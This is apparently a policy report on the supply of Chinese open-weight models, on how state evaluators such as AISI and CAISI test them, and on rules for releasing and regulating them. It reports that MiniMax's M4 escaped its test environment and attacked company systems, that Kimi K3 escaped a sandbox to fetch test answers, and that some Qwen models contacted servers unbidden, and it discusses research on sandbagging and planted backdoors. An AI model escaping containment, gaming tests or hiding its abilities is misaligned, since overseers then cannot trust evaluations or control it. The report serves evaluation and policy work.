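Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, during the consultation, though the model is well over the parameter threshold. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) called it the world's largest open-source model and reported, citing the industry ministry, that Chinese open models had passed 10 billion downloads worldwide. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party, so its approving coverage is good evidence that the leadership still liked open releases a week after the consultation closed.

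State-owned China Telecom also released an open-weight model that month. unwire.hk's *中國電信用華為晶片預訓練 Xing4.1-Preview 動用 8,192 顆* (2026) reports that the company trained the 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Huawei processors. Only the top-ten condition could plausibly apply to a model that small. Its training shows that American chip controls haven't stopped Chinese companies from producing new open models, but a model of this size is little evidence of whether they can keep up with the frontier on Chinese chips.

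Alibaba, by contrast, introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, Ding and Anderson report. Qwen accounts for most downloads of Chinese models, but most people download the small versions, which Alibaba could keep publishing while it sold the largest ones as a service. Alibaba also kept a flagship closed in 2025, long before the draft rules, so the rules may have had little to do with its latest decision. In September the company announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, all of which would need a licence under the draft.

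MiniMax chose a compromise between open and restricted release for its M4 model, according to Mediasat's *Китайская MiniMax представила ИИ-модель M4, оптимизированную для чипов Huawei, а не Nvidia* (2026). The company says that during development M4 found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used code, combined several to escape its test environment, and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax therefore weakened the public version's hacking skills and will offer a separate Cyber version only to research organisations that meet its requirements. It hopes to publish the weights within weeks, after internal and independent safety checks.

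Alibaba also reduced its model's offensive hacking skills, as Tencent and Moonshot did. This makes the models less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to find the flaws they need to repair. A ministry that uses such a model to test its own network may have a weaker tool than the developer has, even if every release arrives on time.

### What could change Beijing's mind

Webster's main argument that open releases will continue is that the Chinese government can stop any release, so it must have found the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. The government also benefits from open models, which attract investors and talent to Chinese companies and undercut American rivals.

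He doubts that fear of dissidents will change this. Anyone in China who used a model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor messages. The hardware for the strongest models can also cost millions of dollars. He thinks a threat to Chinese computer networks is a more likely trigger. In August he saw no sign that the danger was large enough yet, partly because British and American evaluators had found Kimi K3 far behind the best American models at hacking.

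That reassurance weakened the same month, when GLM-5.3 came out. The model appears to match Mythos Preview at attacking browsers, yet Z.ai published its weights, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro more than two months later. The known victims of hackers using Chinese open models have also mostly been outside mainland China. If someone used one of these models to shut down a Chinese bank or power grid, Beijing would have a much stronger reason to act.

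In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, the columnist Thorbecke takes a similar view of the October draft. She writes that Beijing isn't stopping the supply but wants everyone to know that it can. She thinks a cut-off would hurt China's AI industry and do even more damage to foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models.

The main reason to doubt that the supply of open weights will last is that many people now have a reason to hold models back. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking skills as strategic assets. And if Moonshot's founder was right that it makes little sense for a company to give away a leading model, Chinese companies will release fewer open-weight models as they catch up.

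A complete stop in the next year looks unlikely, since the government praises open releases and its draft offers a quick licence for them. It is more likely that companies will gradually split their releases, publishing small and medium-sized models freely while keeping the largest ones private or releasing them later with some skills removed. A state could then go on using Chinese open models for most office work while falling further behind on the hardest tasks.

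### Suppliers outside China

If Chinese releases stopped, a state would have to turn to Mistral, which still publishes open-weight models, or to the American open-weight developers, and most of these are further behind. They may also stop releasing open weights. Meta has turned towards closed models, so a state that chose Llama at its peak in 2024 would have had to find another supplier within about two years.

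Some companies are trying to make the supply less dependent on any one developer. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the Nemotron Coalition, whose members include Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and the Indian developer Sarvam. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the members pool research, data and computing power to build open frontier models. Nvidia has a good commercial reason to continue, because people who run their own models need chips. It could lose interest if a few large cloud companies became the better customers.

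Nvidia is also buying Hugging Face, where most people outside China download models. The same commercial motive gives Nvidia a reason to keep the site open. But Nvidia depends on the American government's goodwill to export its chips, so it might find it hard to refuse if the government asked it to remove Chinese models.

Such a request is possible. The US Treasury Secretary has already threatened to sanction Chinese companies over distillation, and Reuters reports that some American experts want rules on the use of Chinese models. American customers are a strong force against this. MOFCOM, the Chinese commerce ministry, says that nearly 200 American start-ups have asked Washington not to cut off access to Chinese open-source models, because losing access would make them less competitive. The ministry is not neutral, but start-ups that save money with these models have an obvious reason to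 object.

Either government could cut off a third country's access to Chinese models hosted on American clouds. Z.ai, for example, offers its models through Amazon's cloud. Washington could forbid Amazon to host them, and under the October draft Beijing could withhold the licence Z.ai would need to supply its largest ones. Colville told the South China Morning Post that the draft might delay or prevent such partnerships. A ministry that rents a model this way therefore needs both governments to keep allowing it, but one that has stored the weights can keep running the model without permission from either.

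Licence terms are a smaller worry for models a state already has. Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence for open-weight models, grants perpetual, irrevocable permission to anyone who follows its conditions. But a developer can release the next version under stricter terms, such as those Moonshot sets for very large operators. A government that plans to run a model for millions of citizens should check whether such terms apply to it.

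### What a state can do before releases stop

The cheapest precaution is to archive the models. Three copies of ten models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take up about 47 terabytes, which would cost about $2,300 to store even at $50 a terabyte. The archive also needs the software that runs each model, the licence, and a digital fingerprint that lets engineers check whether the file has been altered. It should include raw base models where developers publish them, since these are often easier to adapt. Engineers should run each model from the archive now and then to check that it still works.

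An archive protects a state only against losing models that already exist. To keep up, the state needs a second supplier, and the best time to switch depends on how far behind that supplier is. Suppose a Chinese model is four months behind the frontier when releases stop, and the best alternative is ten months behind but keeps improving at the frontier's pace. The stored Chinese model is better for the first six months. After a year it is 16 months behind, while the alternative is still ten months behind. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every four months, switching to the alternative reduces the shortfall in task length from 16-fold to 5.7-fold.

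The state gives up little in advance for this protection, since it can use the better Chinese model now and rehearse a switch to the alternative. But two suppliers may fail together if both depend on distilling the same American models.

The most ambitious remedy is for several states to pay for a public model themselves. Kotasthane and colleagues estimate that training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs $200 million, which would be $10 million each for 20 countries. The price will rise, and if it rises as fast as the cost of leading models, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, each country's share of a single model would be between $80 million and $430 million in three years. These amounts leave out failed experiments and most staff costs, and a new team would probably need more attempts than an experienced one.

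A pool could spend much less by continuing to train the best archived model instead of training a new one from scratch. MiniMax used about $0.5 million worth of computing for the reinforcement learning stage of its M1 model in 2025. This approach would work for a while, but DeepSeek concluded that further progress may also need stronger base models, which cost much more to train. The states could therefore begin with a small shared team that adapts existing models, and agree in advance on when to pay for a full training run, for example after a year without a strong open release.

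The states would also face the problem MiniMax had with M4. If their model learned to break out of its test environment, each government would want the full version for its own defenders, and some would object to publishing it. A rule that only members may have the full weights would protect those members but leave everyone else with the weaker version, as MiniMax's rule does. The states should settle this before they start training, because a member that dislikes the decision could leave with a copy of the model.

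## What state evaluators can learn from open weights

Before several states agree to publish a shared model, or a ministry uses a downloaded one in its hospitals, someone has to find out what the model can do. AISI does this for the British government and CAISI for the American one. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, but when the two agencies test a closed one, they need the developer's help or have to buy access like any other customer.

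### What holding the weights allows

AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaboration, and tested a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before its release. An institute without such an arrangement can do much less with a closed model.

| What the evaluator wants to do | As an ordinary customer | With the developer's help | With the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat a test on exactly the same model | Until the developer changes or retires it | While the developer keeps that version | At any time |
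| Turn off safeguards | Only by finding a way around them | If the developer agrees | Usually, by retraining |
| Examine the model's internal calculations | No | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| Retrain the model | As far as the service allows | If the developer agrees | Yes |
| Publish the results | Yes, but the developer can close the account | Within any terms it has accepted | Yes, without permission |

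An institute that runs the model on its own machines can also keep its test questions secret.

Being able to repeat a test matters most when a model rarely succeeds. Suppose a model breaks into a simulated network in one attempt out of 50. An evaluator who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and so may miss a danger, because an attacker can keep trying. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would take 149 attempts. At the prices in AISI's July study of how far open-weight models lag at hacking, that many attempts of 100 million tokens each would cost about $180 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro and $6,900 with GLM-5.2. The same attempts through a developer's service would be harder to interpret, because the developer could update the model halfway through.

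### The Kimi K3 assessment

AISI and CAISI had none of these advantages when they jointly assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July, so they had tested only a hosted model. CAISI (2026) explains that the hosting arrangement limited them to a selection of their tests, but does not identify the obstacle.

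One of those tests, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model tries to get as far as it can through a series of increasingly serious steps. It starts by reaching the faulty code and making it crash, then tries to read and write memory that should be off limits, take control of what the program does next, and finally run code of its own choosing. The score evidently gives credit for partial progress, since Kimi K3 got 32% without ever completing the last step.

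The other test was the simulated company network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The table's 76% average score comes from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, and the rest comes from CAISI.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed American models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
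| Flaws through which the model ran its own code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, so the average step reached measures the gap better. CAISI took the one complete attack as evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it access to the network. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

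CAISI also rates models on a common scale of hacking ability, where a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them after such a gain. CAISI usually estimates a model's score from several tests, but it had only ExploitBench for Kimi K3, so the margin of error was wider.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. On launch day, customers could probably use most of its hacking ability. They could probably use less of the American models' ability, because the public versions of those models keep the safeguards that the evaluators had switched off.

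In August, the American company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had escaped through a gap in the internet block of a test environment built on AISI's software and fetched the test's answers from GitHub, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

AISI said in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot then released them with a technical report. No retest seems to have appeared by early December. When CAISI updated its assessment on 12 August, it still called the results preliminary.

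### What a tested model can become

By October, the July results were a poor guide to what someone could build from Kimi K3. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports substantially more computing for that stage than before. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* lists K3.1 Pro at 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with 54.4% for GLM-5.3, 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

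Part of the jump from 32% may come from differences in testing, since the later scores appear to be Moonshot's own and Moonshot may have allowed more attempts or better tools. The rest came from training that anyone with enough money and skill could have given K3 after July. Testing an open-weight model only as released therefore gives a lower bound on what it could do with more training. To estimate how dangerous it could become, an evaluator has to retrain it on hacking tasks and test it again, which requires the weights.

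Moonshot says it tried to limit this danger by removing hacking material from the data and exercises it used to develop K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". ITHome's table lists DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at 85.7% on what seems to be the same test, so the precautions may have kept K3.1 Pro just behind a model that was already available.

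The filtered model is still very capable. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points below Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. Nobody has independently checked Moonshot's two scores. A state evaluator could check the lower one by running the public weights on similar tasks, but could check the higher one only if Moonshot shared the version it kept private.

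### Safeguards that survive retraining

Most safeguards in open-weight models fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would be safer if it had never learned dangerous material. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A keyword filter let through about 92% of documents without further checks. A small language model trained to recognise the risky kind of biology then classified the rest to determine which to remove. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version of the filter removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main training data.

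The researchers measured the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on harmless biology related to biological weapons. They found that always choosing the longest answer would score 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

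On the second test, the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, which the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps.

Circuit breaking, an older safeguard that scrambles a model's internal response to dangerous text, quickly stopped working after even harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles. The same retraining did not increase the filtered models' dangerous knowledge.

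However, the attack that the filtered models withstood took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 an hour each. A state or a criminal group could spend a thousand times as much, and the study doesn't show whether the filter would hold against an attack of that size. Its models were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of practical laboratory skill.

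Filtering also failed when the researchers gave a model a passage containing the answer, because the model could use the passage. Adding circuit breaking helped, but every combination of defences failed when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the passages. This weakness may matter little, since someone who can find the right passage can read it without a model. The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology, but this had no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores.

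Filtering lowered Moonshot's hacking score by less than ten points, a much weaker effect than in the biology study. One likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro started from K3, so filtering the later data couldn't remove skills K3 already had. A state evaluator could test how durable Moonshot's precautions are by retraining the public weights on hacking tasks and counting the steps needed to recover the lost points. Publishing this test would be useful because Tencent and Alibaba have also weakened their models' hacking skills.

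### Models that underperform on purpose

Evaluators who rely on a test result assume that the model performed as well as it could. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model performs below its ability during an evaluation, and a developer could train a model to do this to make it look harmless. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a paper from AISI, describes sandbagging as a main concern of AISI's Model Transparency team.

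In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested the available detection methods with a game between two teams. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions while others were harmless. The harmless models could have odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the other team. The second team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests.

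The detecting team could not do this reliably. Using black-box techniques, which look only at a model's answers, it classified one of the five models correctly, according to Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*. Someone who tossed a coin to decide whether each model was underperforming would get at most one right about one time in five, so the game shows that detection can fail, but not how often.

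With the weights, an evaluator can also examine a model's internals or retrain it, as the detecting team did. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually hides an ability without removing it, so a little more training can bring it back. If a model's score jumps after very few training examples, the model probably already had the skill.

Jordan and Joseph also describe the game's limits. They built both underperforming models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which made the models less varied than they could have been. They used only tests with clear right answers, and hiding ability may be easier in open-ended work such as research. They also say that a model that sandbags in reality might not think of itself as doing so, which matters for methods that look for signs of deception inside a model.

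Researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, Oxford and the MATS programme later studied whether training can stop a model from underperforming even when the people checking it are less capable than the model. They used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to build the test model and may have found a way, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. Outside researchers could do the same experiment because OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

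Governments also want to know whether a foreign model contains hidden instructions. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that attackers may be able to plant these through training data more easily than people had believed. A recent case shows why outside checks are useful. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models raised suspicion by contacting the company's servers without permission, but Colville reports that follow-up research suggests this was probably an accident.

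### What other institutes can do

CAISI has used open weights to publish a series of assessments of Chinese models. In late 2025, it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was behind American models, even older ones such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, at hacking and software engineering, though ahead of earlier open-weight models. In Chinese, the model was censored about as heavily as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI's judgements can help American companies, so it is useful that another country's institute can check them by downloading the same weights.

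Smaller states could do some of this work too. Kimi K3 needs 64 accelerators, which would cost about $43,000 to rent for two weeks at $2 an hour each, and the institute could run the model for any test it liked during that time. It would also have to pay people who can design the tests, and they are harder to find than chips.

An institute in Kenya has good reason to run its own tests even if AISI and CAISI have published theirs. Kimi K2 Thinking's answers on Chinese politics depended on the language, so a model may behave differently in Swahili than it did in English tests. The institute could also test a Kenyan ministry's fine-tuned version of a model, which no foreign evaluator is likely to do.

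Outside tests matter more when developers publish little about their own. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its newest open-weight models without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework. Mistral's published framework covered only input filtering and included no tests of dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues hope that cooperation between developers and bodies such as AISI or the EU's AI Office will lead to common standards, but they stress that this cooperation remains voluntary.

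### What carries over to closed models

Methods developed on open-weight models transfer to closed models better than results do. If a detection technique misses Llama models made to underperform, nobody should rely on it for a more capable closed model. Even if it catches them, it could still fail on the stronger model, which might hide its abilities better.

Some findings are even more useful to closed developers. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge if someone supplies it, which is a weakness in a model that anyone can download. But a closed developer could train on filtered data and connect the model to a database of the removed material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

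The hacking scores of open-weight models show roughly what closed ones could do several months earlier, not what they can do now.

### What stays out of sight

AISI reported a large jump in closed models' hacking ability in December 2026. It tested the models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's defences. Unlike the network in the Kimi K3 assessment, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker. The models started with access to the network but no passwords, and had to gain control of the systems that held the company's research.

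GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models ran their own experiments on the defences and built or repaired tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks.

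Several things made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and a Windows password protection, and nobody was watching for intruders. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It is still strong evidence of progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network. A government that could test only open-weight models would have had no direct evidence of that progress.

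The Zero Energy test also leaves out the safeguards that customers encounter. Developers of closed models run their filters on their own servers, so outsiders have no copy to examine. Outsiders can look for weaknesses as customers, but a developer can replace a filter at any time, as Anthropic did before it restored public access to Fable 5. An evaluator's findings about safeguards may therefore be out of date by the time anyone reads them.

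States have the most trouble seeing what happens inside the companies. Özcan and colleagues point out that outsiders can't verify whether a developer follows its own safety framework or whether the framework works. MiniMax disclosed that its M4 model had attacked the company's own systems during development, but a company could keep such an event secret, and evaluators generally can't force it to hand over its records. Publishing M4's weights would let an institute check how the finished model behaves, but not what its earlier versions did.

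## Regulating the use and modification of open-weight models

No regulator can recall every copy of a published model. But many people use a model through a company or public body that has an address, customers and a reputation to protect, and a state can regulate that organisation.

### Who a state can still reach

The table lists the groups that remain within reach of the law after a developer publishes a model's weights.

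| Group | What a state can require | What the rule misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud companies that run models for customers | Identity checks, cutting off abusers | Models on private machines |
| Libraries such as Hugging Face | Removing files, showing the developer's terms on adapted copies | Copies already saved, and libraries abroad |
| Firms that fine-tune models | Records of what they changed, new safety tests | Anonymous volunteers and foreign firms |
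| Companies and agencies that use models | Following the rules of their own sector | People whom nobody supervises |
| Suppliers to the government | Tests written into contracts | Anyone who doesn't sell to the state |

According to Tse and colleagues, the main places left for identity checks and monitoring are the sites that distribute models and the organisations that deploy them. The sites matter because a skilled team needs to strip out a model's safeguards only once. If it uploads the result, people without those skills can download it. If the site removes the upload, many of those people won't be able to get it.

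When someone adapts a model and uploads the new version to a library, the original developer's restrictions on use often disappear, so the next user may not know about them. Researchers can sometimes work out which model an adapted version came from, and a state could require libraries to restore the terms in those cases, but a determined uploader can disguise the origin.

### What the EU requires of open-weight developers

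The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules for companies that publish general-purpose models, which can do many different kinds of task. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A company that puts such a model on the EU market under its own name is the model's "provider", even if it is based outside the EU and gives the model away. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) notes that offering a model for download is one way of putting it on the market.

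Every provider must publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers must normally also keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Open-source developers are exempt from these last three duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights and architecture under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and they must not make money from it.

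The Commission interprets making money broadly. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a developer loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use or collects downloaders' personal data for anything except security. Moonshot may lose the exemption for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a paid agreement with a very large operator would probably count as making money.

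The exemption also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that line. They must also test the model with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once the developer has published them. Reporting incidents is also harder, since the developer can't see how people use the copies they download.

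Kimi K3.1 Pro probably belongs in this class. It uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so at six operations per active parameter per token, its training would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, a much smaller model, on 14.8 trillion tokens and stayed well below that threshold. R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, should be below it too.

A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the model doesn't belong in the class. The Act defines the class by whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the European Commission says that level of ability isn't fixed. An open-weight developer several months behind the leaders could therefore argue that its model no longer qualifies. The developer has to prove this, and the Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe.

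This definition suits the risk of losing control better than the risk of misuse, since GLM-5.3 would remain just as useful for attacking browsers after several closed models had overtaken it. The Commission can still add a model to the class on its own initiative, based on the model's capabilities or impact.

Providers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that for open-weight models the Code emphasises safeguards before release, because monitoring them afterwards is difficult. Mistral reportedly committed to the Code, while Meta refused to sign.

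The Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025, such as R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Its AI Office can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the market, though for an open-weight model this would remove only the official files.

### When fine-tuning makes a firm responsible

A firm that adapts someone else's model can become a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*. Since firms may struggle to judge this in advance, the Commission's rule of thumb is that a firm becomes a provider if its changes take more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

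If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold for anyone who modifies it is 10^25 operations, a third of the original amount. A firm that fine-tunes the model with 10^22 operations uses only a thousandth of that threshold.

The table below shows what different changes to this model would cost. The costs assume about 10^18 operations per GPU hour, based on DeepSeek's figures for V3, and a price of $2 per GPU hour. The middle row is based on R1, because turning V3 into R1 cost about 5% as much as training V3.

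| Change to the model | Operations | Share of original training | Computing cost | Does the firm become a provider? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 10^22 | 0.03% | about $19,000 | No |
| Training in reasoning, as for R1 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 5% | about $3 million | No |
| Retraining beyond the line | over 10^25 | over 33% | over $19 million | Yes |

Even the cheapest change can greatly alter what a model does, for example by removing most of its safeguards.

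Larger changes below the one-third threshold can also make a model much more capable. If another company had trained V3 to reason, as DeepSeek did, it would have transformed the model using far less than a third of the original computing. The Commission could still call that a significant change, because the threshold is only indicative. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

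According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, when a firm can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the rule's threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other model. A third of 10^23 operations would cost only about $64,000, less than half the cost of the computing for the larger SEA-LION model. A firm therefore has a good reason to estimate the original's computing, and a developer that keeps that figure secret may create paperwork for European firms that adapt its model.

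A firm that modifies a model enough to count as its provider under the EU AI Act has to document only its own changes and the new data it used. But if the original model is classed as having systemic risk, the firm takes on all the duties of providers of systemic-risk models, including notifying the European Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

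The one-third rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that anything a company does to its own model after the main training run counts as work on the same model. Under this reading, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a later stage of Kimi K3, and Moonshot would have to update its records and keep assessing the risks.

A developer can also stay outside these rules by explicitly excluding the EU from distribution, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Europeans could still get the model elsewhere, and the duties would presumably fall on any company that built a product on it.

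States that train a model together would face the same rules. Freshfields says the coordinator of a consortium is typically the provider, so European governments that pooled money for a public model would need to decide early who takes that role.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Schwab and colleagues studied how nineteen countries and the EU govern general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to help find and classify many of the provisions, checked each one against the original text, and asked outside experts to review the findings for every jurisdiction. They also recorded when a search on one of these subjects found nothing.

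One study found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are binding and in force. The EU and Brazil together have 44 of those 85, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own.

The count measures how much governments have written, which may not match how they behave. It leaves out defence and national security. Many of its categories also come from EU law, which helps explain why the EU covers them best.

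Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid an ability and 13 forbid a harmful result. Prohibitions on use suit open-weight models in one way, because they still apply after release. For example, a ban on making sexual images of children covers someone with a private copy of a model as well as a customer of a closed service. A ban on an ability is most effective before a developer publishes the weights, but the jurisdictions with these prohibitions have little control over the companies that train the leading models.

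The authorities can enforce a prohibition on use only after they notice that someone has broken it. But 56% of the prohibitions don't specify how to detect a breach, and only about eight of the 127 name a monitor other than the party that has to comply.

Testing has a similar weakness. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. If AISI found that a downloadable model was dangerous, it would have no power to stop a British company from using it. Of 136 provisions on testing, six are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's law and one in South Korea's, apply to the company that built the model.

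Regulators that supervise an industry can make up for some of this. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI in 2026 that is formally advisory, but a bank that ignored it would risk its licence. A bank is also accountable to its supervisor for the model it uses, whether the model is open or closed and wherever it was developed. However, financial regulators often require reports only of familiar events such as fraud or data breaches, so a serious model failure that causes neither may go unreported.

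### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and the EU are the only jurisdictions in the study that have written their own binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. South Korea's AI Basic Act dates from January 2025 and its implementing decree from January 2026. Both were in force when the study closed on 30 July. They require companies that develop or deploy AI to assess and manage its risks, but exempt systems used only for defence or national security.

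The decree also defines a class of high-performance models, limited to those that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology and could have a severe impact. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10^25 operations as of October 2026, so the same model can be in the EU's class but outside South Korea's.

| Operations used in training | EU | South Korea |
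| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.9 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-V3) | No presumption of systemic risk | Outside the class |
| 2 × 10^25 (largest Chinese runs) | Presumed to have systemic risk | Outside the class |
| Over 10^26 | Presumed to have systemic risk | Inside, if it meets the other two conditions |

South Korea's strictest rules therefore don't yet cover the Chinese models that Korean companies are most likely to download. Companies that deploy these models still have to meet the Act's general duties. The Act has no system for reporting serious incidents, although a draft rule for operators of high-performance models was out for consultation in summer 2026. Under voluntary guidelines, financial companies should tell their supervisory authority as soon as they think a serious AI incident may occur.

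Japan relies on guidance, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding Japanese provision on general-purpose models. An expert they interviewed said Japanese companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Guidance can therefore have more effect than its legal status suggests, although companies abroad have less reason to follow it.

The government also sets conditions when it buys AI. Under a 2026 guideline, suppliers have to complete check sheets and test a system before launch and again after a major update to the model. This works well for open-weight models because the government can refuse to pay a Japanese supplier that hasn't tested what it built on DeepSeek's or Alibaba's weights, without needing any power over those companies. The government could also use the check sheets to find out which base model a supplier used, which outsiders had to discover for themselves with Rakuten's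 model.

### Rules for deciding what to release

The framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026 aims to prevent problems before the weights are public. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The developer can publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even if someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards.
- **Yellow:** The developer restricts access or releases the model in stages, for example to vetted researchers or as a hosted service.
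- **Red:** The developer suspends the release until it has reassessed the model.

The framework advises developers to judge a model by the most dangerous version that a well-funded group could make from it. An open-weight model should therefore count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Developers should also repeat the relevant tests after a major change to the training data, tools or method of release.

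The acceptable level of risk depends partly on how well society could withstand the harm, which is hard to judge for a model that anyone can download. A developer in Beijing might decide that Chinese hospitals and power companies are ready for a model, but releasing it would also make it available to attackers in countries with much weaker defences.

Z.ai, which helped write the framework, presents its release of GLM-5.3 as an example of the yellow zone. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access, and Z.ai published the weights last. If a developer later decides that a published model belongs in the red zone, it can only warn people and ask libraries and hosts to help.

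The framework is voluntary, and Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model and causes harm. A government could make some of the framework's advice binding on organisations it can regulate. It could require suppliers to run these tests on retrained versions of their models, and ask cloud companies to check who is renting the models in the yellow zone.

### What the rules cannot reach

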